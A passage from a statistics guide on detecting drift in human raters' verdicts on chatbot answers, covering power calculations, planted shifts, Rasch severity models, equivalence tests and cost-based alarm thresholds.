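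An organisation with a large set of past verdicts can draw simulated verdicts from it instead of assuming a model. It must draw whole raters, so that each rater's verdicts stay together. Pandita and colleagues did this with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated. With 5,000 ratings, a difference in accuracy between two simulated models had a p-value of 0.045. Drawing raters separately for every conversation, which breaks the link between one person's verdicts, gave a misleading p-value of 0.019. Twelve raters are too few for this method to show how other people might behave, so a small panel needs the threshold model.

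The less favourable assumptions can concern the structure of the data as well as the amount of noise. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) simulated 1,000 datasets for each sample size, using variances from its pilot, then repeated the calculation with the number of topics varying between 13 and 17 instead of fixed.

### Three designs with the same number of verdicts

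Suppose the organisation pays raters by the verdict, can afford 4,800 verdicts a round, and already has enough trained people. It could ask 12 raters to judge 400 cases each, or 48 raters to judge the same 100 cases. A third option is the earlier plan for 12 raters, with 60 cases from each of four high-stakes types and ten from each of the other 16 types.

The table gives the minimum detectable shift in percentage points for each design. The values come from the variance formulas in the earlier sections, not from a simulation.

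| Real change | 12 raters, 400 cases | 48 raters, 100 cases | 12 raters, 400 cases, mostly high-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General shift, no round effects | 5.7 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| General shift, round effects of 1.5 points | 7.9 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Slow drift over 12 monthly rounds | 0.6 a month | 0.4 a month | 0.6 a month |
| Shift in one high-stakes type | 13.6 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Shift in one other type | 19.5 | 13.7 | 25.7 |

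The calculations assume 20% flips, individual changes with a standard deviation of 6 points (both overall and within a type), no missing verdicts and conclusions about only the stored cases. All rows except the drift row compare two rounds. The drift row includes round effects of 1.5 points and lets raters' own drift rates vary by 0.5 points a month. The second and third rows treat the size of the noise as known, while the others use t-tests. The last two rows leave out round effects and assign 4% of the 5% false-alarm rate to the four high-stakes types in all three designs.

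More raters make every kind of change easier to detect, but they help much less when all the verdicts in a round can shift together. Using 48 raters lowers the minimum detectable general shift by 2.6 points without round effects, but by only 1.2 points with round effects of 1.5 points. An organisation should therefore measure its round effects before it pays for a larger panel.

The 48-rater design also has only five cases of each type. If shifts vary between cases of the same type with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the conclusion is meant to cover the whole type, the standard error for one type rises from 3.0 to 5.4 points. With 12 raters and 20 cases per type, it rises only from 3.4 to 4.0 points. Splitting the 48 raters and the 400 cases into four groups, as suggested earlier, would reduce the standard error for the 48-rater design to about 3.8 points.

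The comparison changes if the organisation has to recruit. If each extra rater costs as much as 500 pairs of verdicts, as assumed earlier, the budget for one comparison of two rounds with 12 raters judging 400 cases each would cover only 18 raters judging 100 cases each. The 18 raters could detect a general shift of 5.2 points, slightly smaller than the 12 could detect, but a shift in a high-stakes type would have to reach 18.7 points. An organisation that has 12 trained raters and knows which errors would do the most damage would use its budget better by concentrating the cases, provided it can accept missing more shifts in the other 16 types.

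An organisation that ran all three kinds of test in the table (pooled, trend and by type) at 5% each would raise a false alarm in up to 15% of audits where the verdicts had not shifted. Dividing the 5% among the tests is stricter than necessary, because they use many of the same verdicts. The tuning step of the simulation finds limits that account for this overlap.

A simulated version of the table should have a row for each combination of design and planted change, and columns for the false-alarm rate, the detection rate, the median delay, the share of audits that end with no alarm, and the simulation's own standard error. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 medical statistics articles that used simulation, and 93 did not mention the simulation's error. The analyst should state every assumption beside the table, including the case mix, the size and duration of each source of noise, the pattern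 of missing verdicts, the length of the baseline, the exact alarm limits and the number of runs. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* offers a template for fixing these choices in advance.

### Planting a shift in the working audit

A simulation cannot reveal that the software shows raters their old verdicts, or that an analyst has loaded the wrong baseline. The organisation can check the analysis with little effort by editing a copy of one round's real verdicts. In the running example, rejections make up 40% of the verdicts, so changing a random eighth of them to approvals would plant a 5-point shift towards leniency. The analyst should receive both the edited and the original copy, without knowing which is which.

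Testing the whole process requires people who change their severity on instruction. The organisation should use extra raters for this if it can, because the regular ones might not return to their old standard afterwards. The extra raters first judge the fixed cases normally to set a baseline for each rater. A colleague who takes no part in the analysis then gives some of them new instructions and the others a neutral message of similar length. None of these verdicts should reach the training data or affect real approvals.

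A concrete instruction to raters is better than "be more lenient" because its effect is easier to predict. For example, the organisation could tell raters to start approving medical answers that fail to mention side effects. It can then count the stored cases that the new rule covers to estimate how large the planted shift should be. To imitate drift, it can extend the rule to more cases each month.

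The number of instructed raters matters too. If all 12 members of a test panel became 5 points more lenient, the average shift would be 2.7 standard errors. If only four became more lenient, by 15 points each, the average shift would still be 5 points, but the larger differences between raters would reduce this to about 1.8 standard errors, and the audit would probably miss it.

Planted shifts are mainly useful for finding faults in the audit procedure. Running enough of them to measure power precisely would take too many resources. If the audit found eight of ten planted shifts, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from 44% to 97%.

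### A model that tracks each rater's severity

Few studies have tested a method on raters who were told to drift. Uto did so with the model of day-to-day severity mentioned in the section on trends. Ten ordinary raters scored 134 student essays on a five-category scale, grading a quarter of the essays each day in a separate random order for each rater. Five more raters graded the same essays, two with instructions to favour certain scores and three with instructions to change their severity.

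The method is a many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of the work from the severity of the person who scores it. For essay j, rater r and day t, the log-odds of receiving score k instead of k − 1 are

1.7 × (θ(j) − β(r,t) − d(r,k))

where θ is the essay's quality, β the rater's severity that day and d the rater's reluctance to take that particular step up the scale. Each day's severity varies around the previous day's with a standard deviation σ, which differs between raters and shows how much each one tends to move. The model is Bayesian, so it combines the scores with prior assumptions, including one about how common large values of σ are.

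| Rater | Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Grow more severe | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 12 | Grow more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| 13 | Alternate | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 4 | None | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| 9 | None | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.10 |

Values are in standard deviations of essay quality, and higher values mean greater severity. The model recovered the direction of every instructed change. But rater 4, who was not told to drift, had a larger σ than rater 12, who was. Any cut-off on σ that flagged rater 12 would also have flagged rater 4. Flagging rater 4 would not necessarily be a false alarm, because that rater's standard may really have shifted.

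The instructions specified no amounts, so we cannot tell from this experiment how accurate the estimates were. Uto measured accuracy in simulations, where the true severities were known. When every rater scored every essay, the typical error in a day's severity was 0.17, compared with 0.24 for a version that treated the days as unrelated. With two raters per essay, the errors were 0.28 and 0.40. These results are somewhat biased in the model's favour because the simulated data followed its assumptions. With sparse data, a prior that made drift rare made real changes look smaller, and a loose prior made stable raters look erratic, so an analyst should try several priors.

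Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, extend this family of models to let a score depend on the case the rater judged just before, and to let raters become better or worse at telling good work from bad. They caution that conclusions about raters in general are difficult to draw from a small panel, such as five raters. A more elaborate model can describe 12 overseers in more detail, but it does not make up for having so few.

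### Why instructed drift may be easier to find

The instructed changes in the essay study were very large. In a yes-or-no version of the model, rater 11's acceptance rate would have fallen by about 39 points in four days, and rater 12's would have risen by about 21. Chen and colleagues found a natural change of about 2 points a month on Chatbot Arena. A method that detects the instructed changes could easily miss one this small.

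People following an instruction also tend to apply it to everything they judge, while a natural change may affect only some cases. Zhang and Esposito model a reviewer's severity separately for each category of failure, and warn that a single correction for leniency would leave errors in individual categories. In the threshold model, a small natural change mostly affects borderline verdicts, but a rater trying to be harsh may also reject clearly good answers.

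Natural changes are also harder than planted shifts to tell apart from round effects. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the second annotator's use of "annoying" jumped between batches but stayed flat within each one. The annotator had labelled the batches on different days, so the increase could have been a round effect rather than drift. The organisation knows when a planted shift starts, so it doesn't have to work out whether such a jump was temporary.

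Natural drift may be easier to detect in one respect. Chen and colleagues could predict the drift on one model's pairs from the drift on other models' pairs, which suggests a widely shared change. If all 12 raters shift together, their average shows it more clearly than if only a few are following an instruction to shift. A realistic exercise would therefore give the whole test panel the same small shift, about 2 points a month, only in borderline cases.

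## What an alarm or its absence shows

An organisation that plants a shift knows what the audit should find. In a real audit, it has only an estimate with some uncertainty and must decide whether the estimate justifies retraining the raters, telling managers that standards are stable, or collecting more verdicts.

### A rise that was not significant

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* shows how hard it can be to detect a small shift. In each of two surveys, 63 researchers at Duke University gave seven ideas an overall score from 0 to 10. Six ideas came from an AI system. The seventh summarised a published paper close to the researcher's own field and appeared unchanged in both surveys. Its average score rose by 0.44 points (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01, p = 0.121).

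Chance alone would produce a change at least this large about one time in eight, so this result does not establish that the scientists became more lenient. It also does not show that their standards were stable, because the interval includes a rise of a full point. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the average rise was 0.198 standard deviations. A study with 63 raters would detect a true shift of that size about 35% of the time. For 80% power, it would need 7.85/0.198², or about 200 raters.

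A few people had a large influence on the result. The researchers compared several rules for removing outliers. Four of the rules removed one participant, whose score must have risen by 8 or 9 points, and this lowered the average rise to 0.31 (p = 0.226). A stricter rule removed three people and gave an average rise of 0.48 (p = 0.036).

The repeat reliability was about 0.59, so lasting differences accounted for roughly 59% of the variation in scores, and changes between the surveys accounted for the rest. One person's score would have had to move by 4.4 points to stand out from this noise.

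The study's title is reasonable if "drifts" means that individual ratings move in either direction. But the paper also concludes that overall leniency drifted, which would require a shared shift that the data do not establish. It treats the importance scientists gave to qualities such as originality and clarity as stable, because no change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The smallest corrected p-value for those changes was 0.071, lower than the 0.121 for the supposed drift in leniency, and neither result establishes a change or stability.

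A third conclusion has the same weakness. The researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the first survey's ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. After subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea, the researchers found a difference of −0.16 and concluded that the gain had disappeared. But the interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the full 0.29-point gain could still be real.

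### What one repeated case leaves open

With one repeated idea per person, nobody can tell whether a scientist's general standard changed or only the score for that idea. If the spread of 2.2 points came entirely from noise in single ratings, repeating seven ideas per person would reduce the standard error of the average from 0.28 to about 0.11 points. If it came entirely from people changing their general standards, the standard error would stay at 0.28. The figure of 200 raters therefore applies only to studies that repeat one idea per person.

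The repeated ideas were also unusual, because they came from published papers and scored well above the AI ideas. Scientists could have become more lenient about weak AI proposals without changing their view of good published work.

A separate group of 24 researchers rated all seven ideas twice. Their scores rose by 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. The paper treats this as exploratory evidence that repeating the survey does not raise scores by itself. But the interval includes the main group's rise of 0.44, so repetition could account for all of it.

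### Supporting a claim of stability

An organisation that claims standards are stable should at least report the interval around the measured shift and the audit's minimum detectable shift. For the 12 raters in the running example, a report might give a rise of 2.0 points, a 95% interval from −1.6 to 5.6, and a minimum detectable shift of 5.2. A reader can then see that the audit found no significant change and that a harmful change remains possible.

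A stronger claim needs an equivalence test. The organisation chooses the smallest shift that matters, say 3 points, and presumes that the real shift is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) explains the usual method, which is to run two one-sided tests, one against a shift of +3 points and one against −3. If both are significant at 5%, the organisation can conclude that the shift is between −3 and +3 points. Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range.

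Together with the ordinary test against zero, this gives four possible results:

| Measured shift | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1.0 | −1.1 to 2.1 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Any shift is smaller than 3 points |
| 1.2 points | 0.5 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 0.2 to 2.2 | There is a shift, but it is smaller than 3 points |
| 5.0 points | 1.85 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 1.4 to 8.6 | There is a shift, and it may exceed 3 points |
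| 2.0 points | 1.85 | −1.0 to 5.0 | −1.6 to 5.6 | Inconclusive |

The scientists' study has a 90% interval from −0.03 to 0.91, so it would be inconclusive with a limit of half a point but would pass the equivalence test with a limit of 1 point. An organisation must therefore set the limit before it sees the data, because afterwards it can always find one that its result satisfies.

For independent pairs of verdicts and a true shift of zero, the number of pairs needed is

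n = [z(a) + z(b/2)]² f/Δ²

where f is the flip rate and Δ the limit. The audit can fail on either side, so the formula divides the 20% risk of failure in two. With z(a) at 1.645, z(b/2) at 1.28, 20% flips and a limit of 3 points, the result is about 1,900 pairs, compared with 1,742 to detect a 3-point shift. If the verdicts have really moved by 1 point, the audit needs about 3,100 pairs, because the true value is closer to the limit. An organisation that worries only about leniency can drop the test against −3, and would then need about 1,370 pairs if nothing has shifted.

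The panel of 12 is too small to show that a shift is within 3 points. Even if it measured a shift of exactly zero, its 90% interval would typically extend 3.3 points either way. With the rater differences assumed earlier and no round effects, about 40 raters with 400 cases each would be needed.

When researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for a limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have enough power to detect. This is a poor rule for an audit, because a smaller panel would widen the limit and make stability easier to claim. The limit should be based on the harm a shift would do, as the target shift is.

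An example in Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* shows how much sample size matters. Two groups of 15 people differ by 0.32 points in mood, and the researchers care about differences of half a point or more. The result is inconclusive. With 200 people per group and the same averages and spread, the difference is significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than half a point.

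A steady approval rate in daily work is weaker evidence of stability than an inconclusive audit. The share of "both are bad" votes across Chatbot Arena ended near where it began, yet Chen and colleagues estimate that by then the average model would have scored 78% against the average model of 2023. The models had improved while the voters had become harsher, and the two changes roughly offset each other in the overall share.

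### Power calculated after the result

Some analysts try to interpret a nonsignificant result by calculating "observed power", the audit's power to detect the shift it measured. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles recommending power calculations of this general kind in 19 applied journals. They showed that observed power is only the p-value in another form. In a standard two-sided test, p = 0.05 always corresponds to about 50% power, and p = 0.121 to about 35%.

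The 35% calculated above for the scientists' study therefore adds no information beyond the study's p-value. It is useful only for planning. Someone who wanted to detect a true shift of 0.198 standard deviations could conclude that 63 raters would be too few and that they would need about 200. The University of Texas' *Common Misteaks* likewise accepts some retrospective calculations as a guide to a future study but not as a description of the finished one.

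The measured shift is unreliable even for planning, because its interval of −0.12 to 1.01 points includes shifts that 40 raters could detect and others that thousands would miss. A planner who cares about a shift of half a point should calculate the sample size from that figure, which gives about 155 raters, regardless of what the first study found.

Observed power can also lead an analyst to misjudge which result is stronger evidence of no shift. Suppose one audit gives p = 0.08 and another gives p = 0.60. The first has higher observed power, so an analyst might treat its failure to find a shift as stronger evidence of no shift, even though its data are less compatible with no shift. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

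They also warn against treating the minimum detectable shift as an upper limit on the true one. For the scientists' study it is about 0.8 points, but the 95% interval extends to 1.01. The analyst should use the interval to judge how large the shift could be, because it shows which shifts are compatible with the data, while the minimum detectable shift is the smallest one the design could usually find.

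A power calculation done after the data are collected can still be valid. Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) argues that "post hoc" describes only when an analysis takes place. An analyst who finds out after an audit that it had 37% power to detect a 3-point shift has learned something about the audit's design, because the 3-point figure was derived from the harm such a shift would do rather than from the observed verdicts.

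### Why alarms from weak audits exaggerate

For the panel of 12, an estimated shift is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 1.85, or 3.6 points. Any estimate that triggers an alarm is therefore at least 3.6 points, even if the true shift is 1 point. The table shows the consequences, treating the standard error of 1.85 as known.

| True shift | Chance of an alarm | Average estimate when there is an alarm | Exaggeration | Alarms in the wrong direction |
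|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 4.4 points | 4.4 times | 7% |
| 2 points | 19% | 4.6 points | 2.3 times | under 1% |
| 3 points | 37% | 4.9 points | 1.6 times | almost none |
| 5.2 points | 80% | 5.8 points | 1.1 times | almost none |

The average estimate hardly changes as the true shift rises from 1 to 3 points, so an alarm from this panel does little to distinguish a trivial shift from one worth retraining for.

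Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating how much a significant result would exaggerate the effect and how likely it is to have the wrong sign. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. This 8-point difference was significant (p = 0.015), but earlier research on births had usually found differences of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average.

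The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the data, because the exaggerated estimate would make the study look stronger than it was. Auditors can take one from earlier rounds or from studies of similar raters. If an organisation expects drift of about 2 points and its panel reports 5, most of the 3-point difference is probably luck.

Statisticians agree about the problem but disagree about the method. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the wrong-sign calculation incoherent and prefers to teach people the smallest estimate that can reach significance, which is 3.6 points here. Gelman replied that these calculations are more valuable than traditional power analysis when people select results by significance. For an audit, the 3.6-point threshold is easier to explain, and the table also shows how misleading estimates just above it can be.

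### Checking and confirming an alarm

Before asking why the raters changed, the organisation should rule out ordinary causes, starting with the quickest to check. The analyst may have loaded the wrong baseline, or some verdicts may be missing. The screen or the instructions may have changed. Some raters may have left. An audit set chosen by baseline verdicts can also produce a false shift through regression to the mean.

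A stored answer can also become wrong because the facts change. If health authorities withdraw a drug after the baseline, raters should now reject an answer that recommended it, and those who do are applying the same standard as before. The analyst should look for such answers among the flipped cases, then repeat the calculation after removing every case that depends on the changed fact, including those that did not flip.

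Scores may also depend on the surrounding material. In the scientists' study, the repeated idea appeared among different AI ideas in the second survey. Its scores tended to be lower when better ideas came before it, by 0.41 points for each standard deviation of their quality. This effect is not significant (interval −0.97 to 0.16), but its estimated size is about the same as that of the supposed drift. A small study's failure to confirm such a cause is not enough reason to dismiss it.

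If no ordinary cause explains the alarm, the organisation should test for the shift again in a later round, on reserved cases that already have baseline verdicts. A round effect may have faded by then, and the new flips are independent of those that set off the alarm. The second estimate is also a better guide to the size of the shift because, unlike the first, it was not selected for being large. The organisation should report it separately, since averaging the two would bring back some of the first estimate's exaggeration.

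The second test uses new cases but the same 12 raters. If they happened to drift towards leniency for reasons unrelated to the work, they will probably be lenient on the reserved cases too. The second test can confirm that this panel has shifted, which may be enough to justify retraining it. To find out whether the work makes raters in general more lenient, the organisation needs other raters with their own baselines.

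The confirmation study also needs enough raters. An organisation that planned it around an estimated shift of 4.9 points would recruit about 14. If the true shift were 3 points, a study of that size would detect it only about 40% of the time, and the organisation might wrongly dismiss the first alarm. It should instead plan for the smallest shift that matters. If that is 3 points, the study needs 36 raters.

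Even a confirmed shift may be too small to act on. An audit needs 626 independent pairs to show that a true 5-point shift differs from zero, but about 3,900 to show that it exceeds 3 points.

### Prior chances and costs

How much an alarm should worry an organisation depends on how likely a shift was beforehand. Suppose either nothing has changed or the verdicts have shifted by 3 points, and the audit has a 5% false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a shift is real is then:

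| Chance of a shift beforehand | Power | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 45% | 7% |
| 10% | 80% | 64% | 2% |
| 50% | 37% | 88% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 17% |

The panel of 12 has 37% power, so an audit without an alarm gives little reassurance to an organisation that already had good reason to expect drift. It lowers the estimated chance of a shift only from 50% to 40%.

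The usual 5% level does not depend on this prior chance or on how harmful false alarms and misses are. Lakens (2019) cites Jerzy Neyman's 1957 advice that the level should vary from problem to problem, and describes two ways to choose it: minimise the combined rate of false alarms and misses, or make the two rates equal. Lakens and Maier (2025), in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, provide software for both.

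An audit can go further and minimise the expected cost. For a one-sided test that has to distinguish no shift from a shift of δ standard errors, the best alarm line, in standard errors, is

δ/2 + ln(K)/δ

where K is the chance of no shift times the cost of a false alarm, divided by the chance of a shift times the cost of a miss. At this line, the likelihood ratio from the monthly bets equals K.

In the earlier example, each point of leniency cost $5,000 a month, and retraining cost $30,000 and worked for two months. Retraining after a 6-point shift would therefore save $60,000, so missing the shift loses the organisation $30,000 after subtracting the cost of retraining. Retraining when there was no shift also loses $30,000. The organisation could instead spend $5,000 to investigate each alarm and retrain only if the shift was real. The table is based on an investigation that always determines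 correctly whether the shift was real, and on a standard error of 1.85 points for the panel.

| Chance of a 6-point shift | Response to an alarm | Best alarm line | False-alarm rate | Shifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retrain at once | 4.3 points | 1% | 17% |
| 10% | Investigate first | 3.3 points | 4% | 7% |
| 50% | Retrain at once | 3.0 points | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | Investigate first | 2.1 points | 13% | 2% |

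A lower alarm line is worthwhile when investigations are cheap, because a false alarm then wastes $5,000 instead of $30,000. The 13% rate in the last row is the cheapest choice for an organisation that expects drift and can check an alarm cheaply, though it would look careless in a scientific paper. If a missed shift could let dangerous medical advice through, the line should be lower still.

Very large audits have the opposite problem. *Justify Your Alpha*, the primer that Lakens and Maier's software accompanies, notes that when power is very high, a p-value just under 0.05 can be more likely if there is no effect than if there is one. It recommends lowering the significance level as the sample grows. For a 3-point target and 20% flips, the problem begins at about 3,400 independent pairs. An audit of that size should use a stricter level than 5%, or it will raise alarms on results that are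 more likely under no shift than under the shift it was designed to find.

Nobody knows the prior chance exactly. The volunteers on Chatbot Arena became markedly harsher, while trained examiners often changed little, so a reasonable organisation could set it anywhere between 10% and 50%. The organisation should calculate the alarm line for both ends of that range and choose one before the round begins, because anyone who has already seen the verdicts can pick a prior that produces the answer they want.
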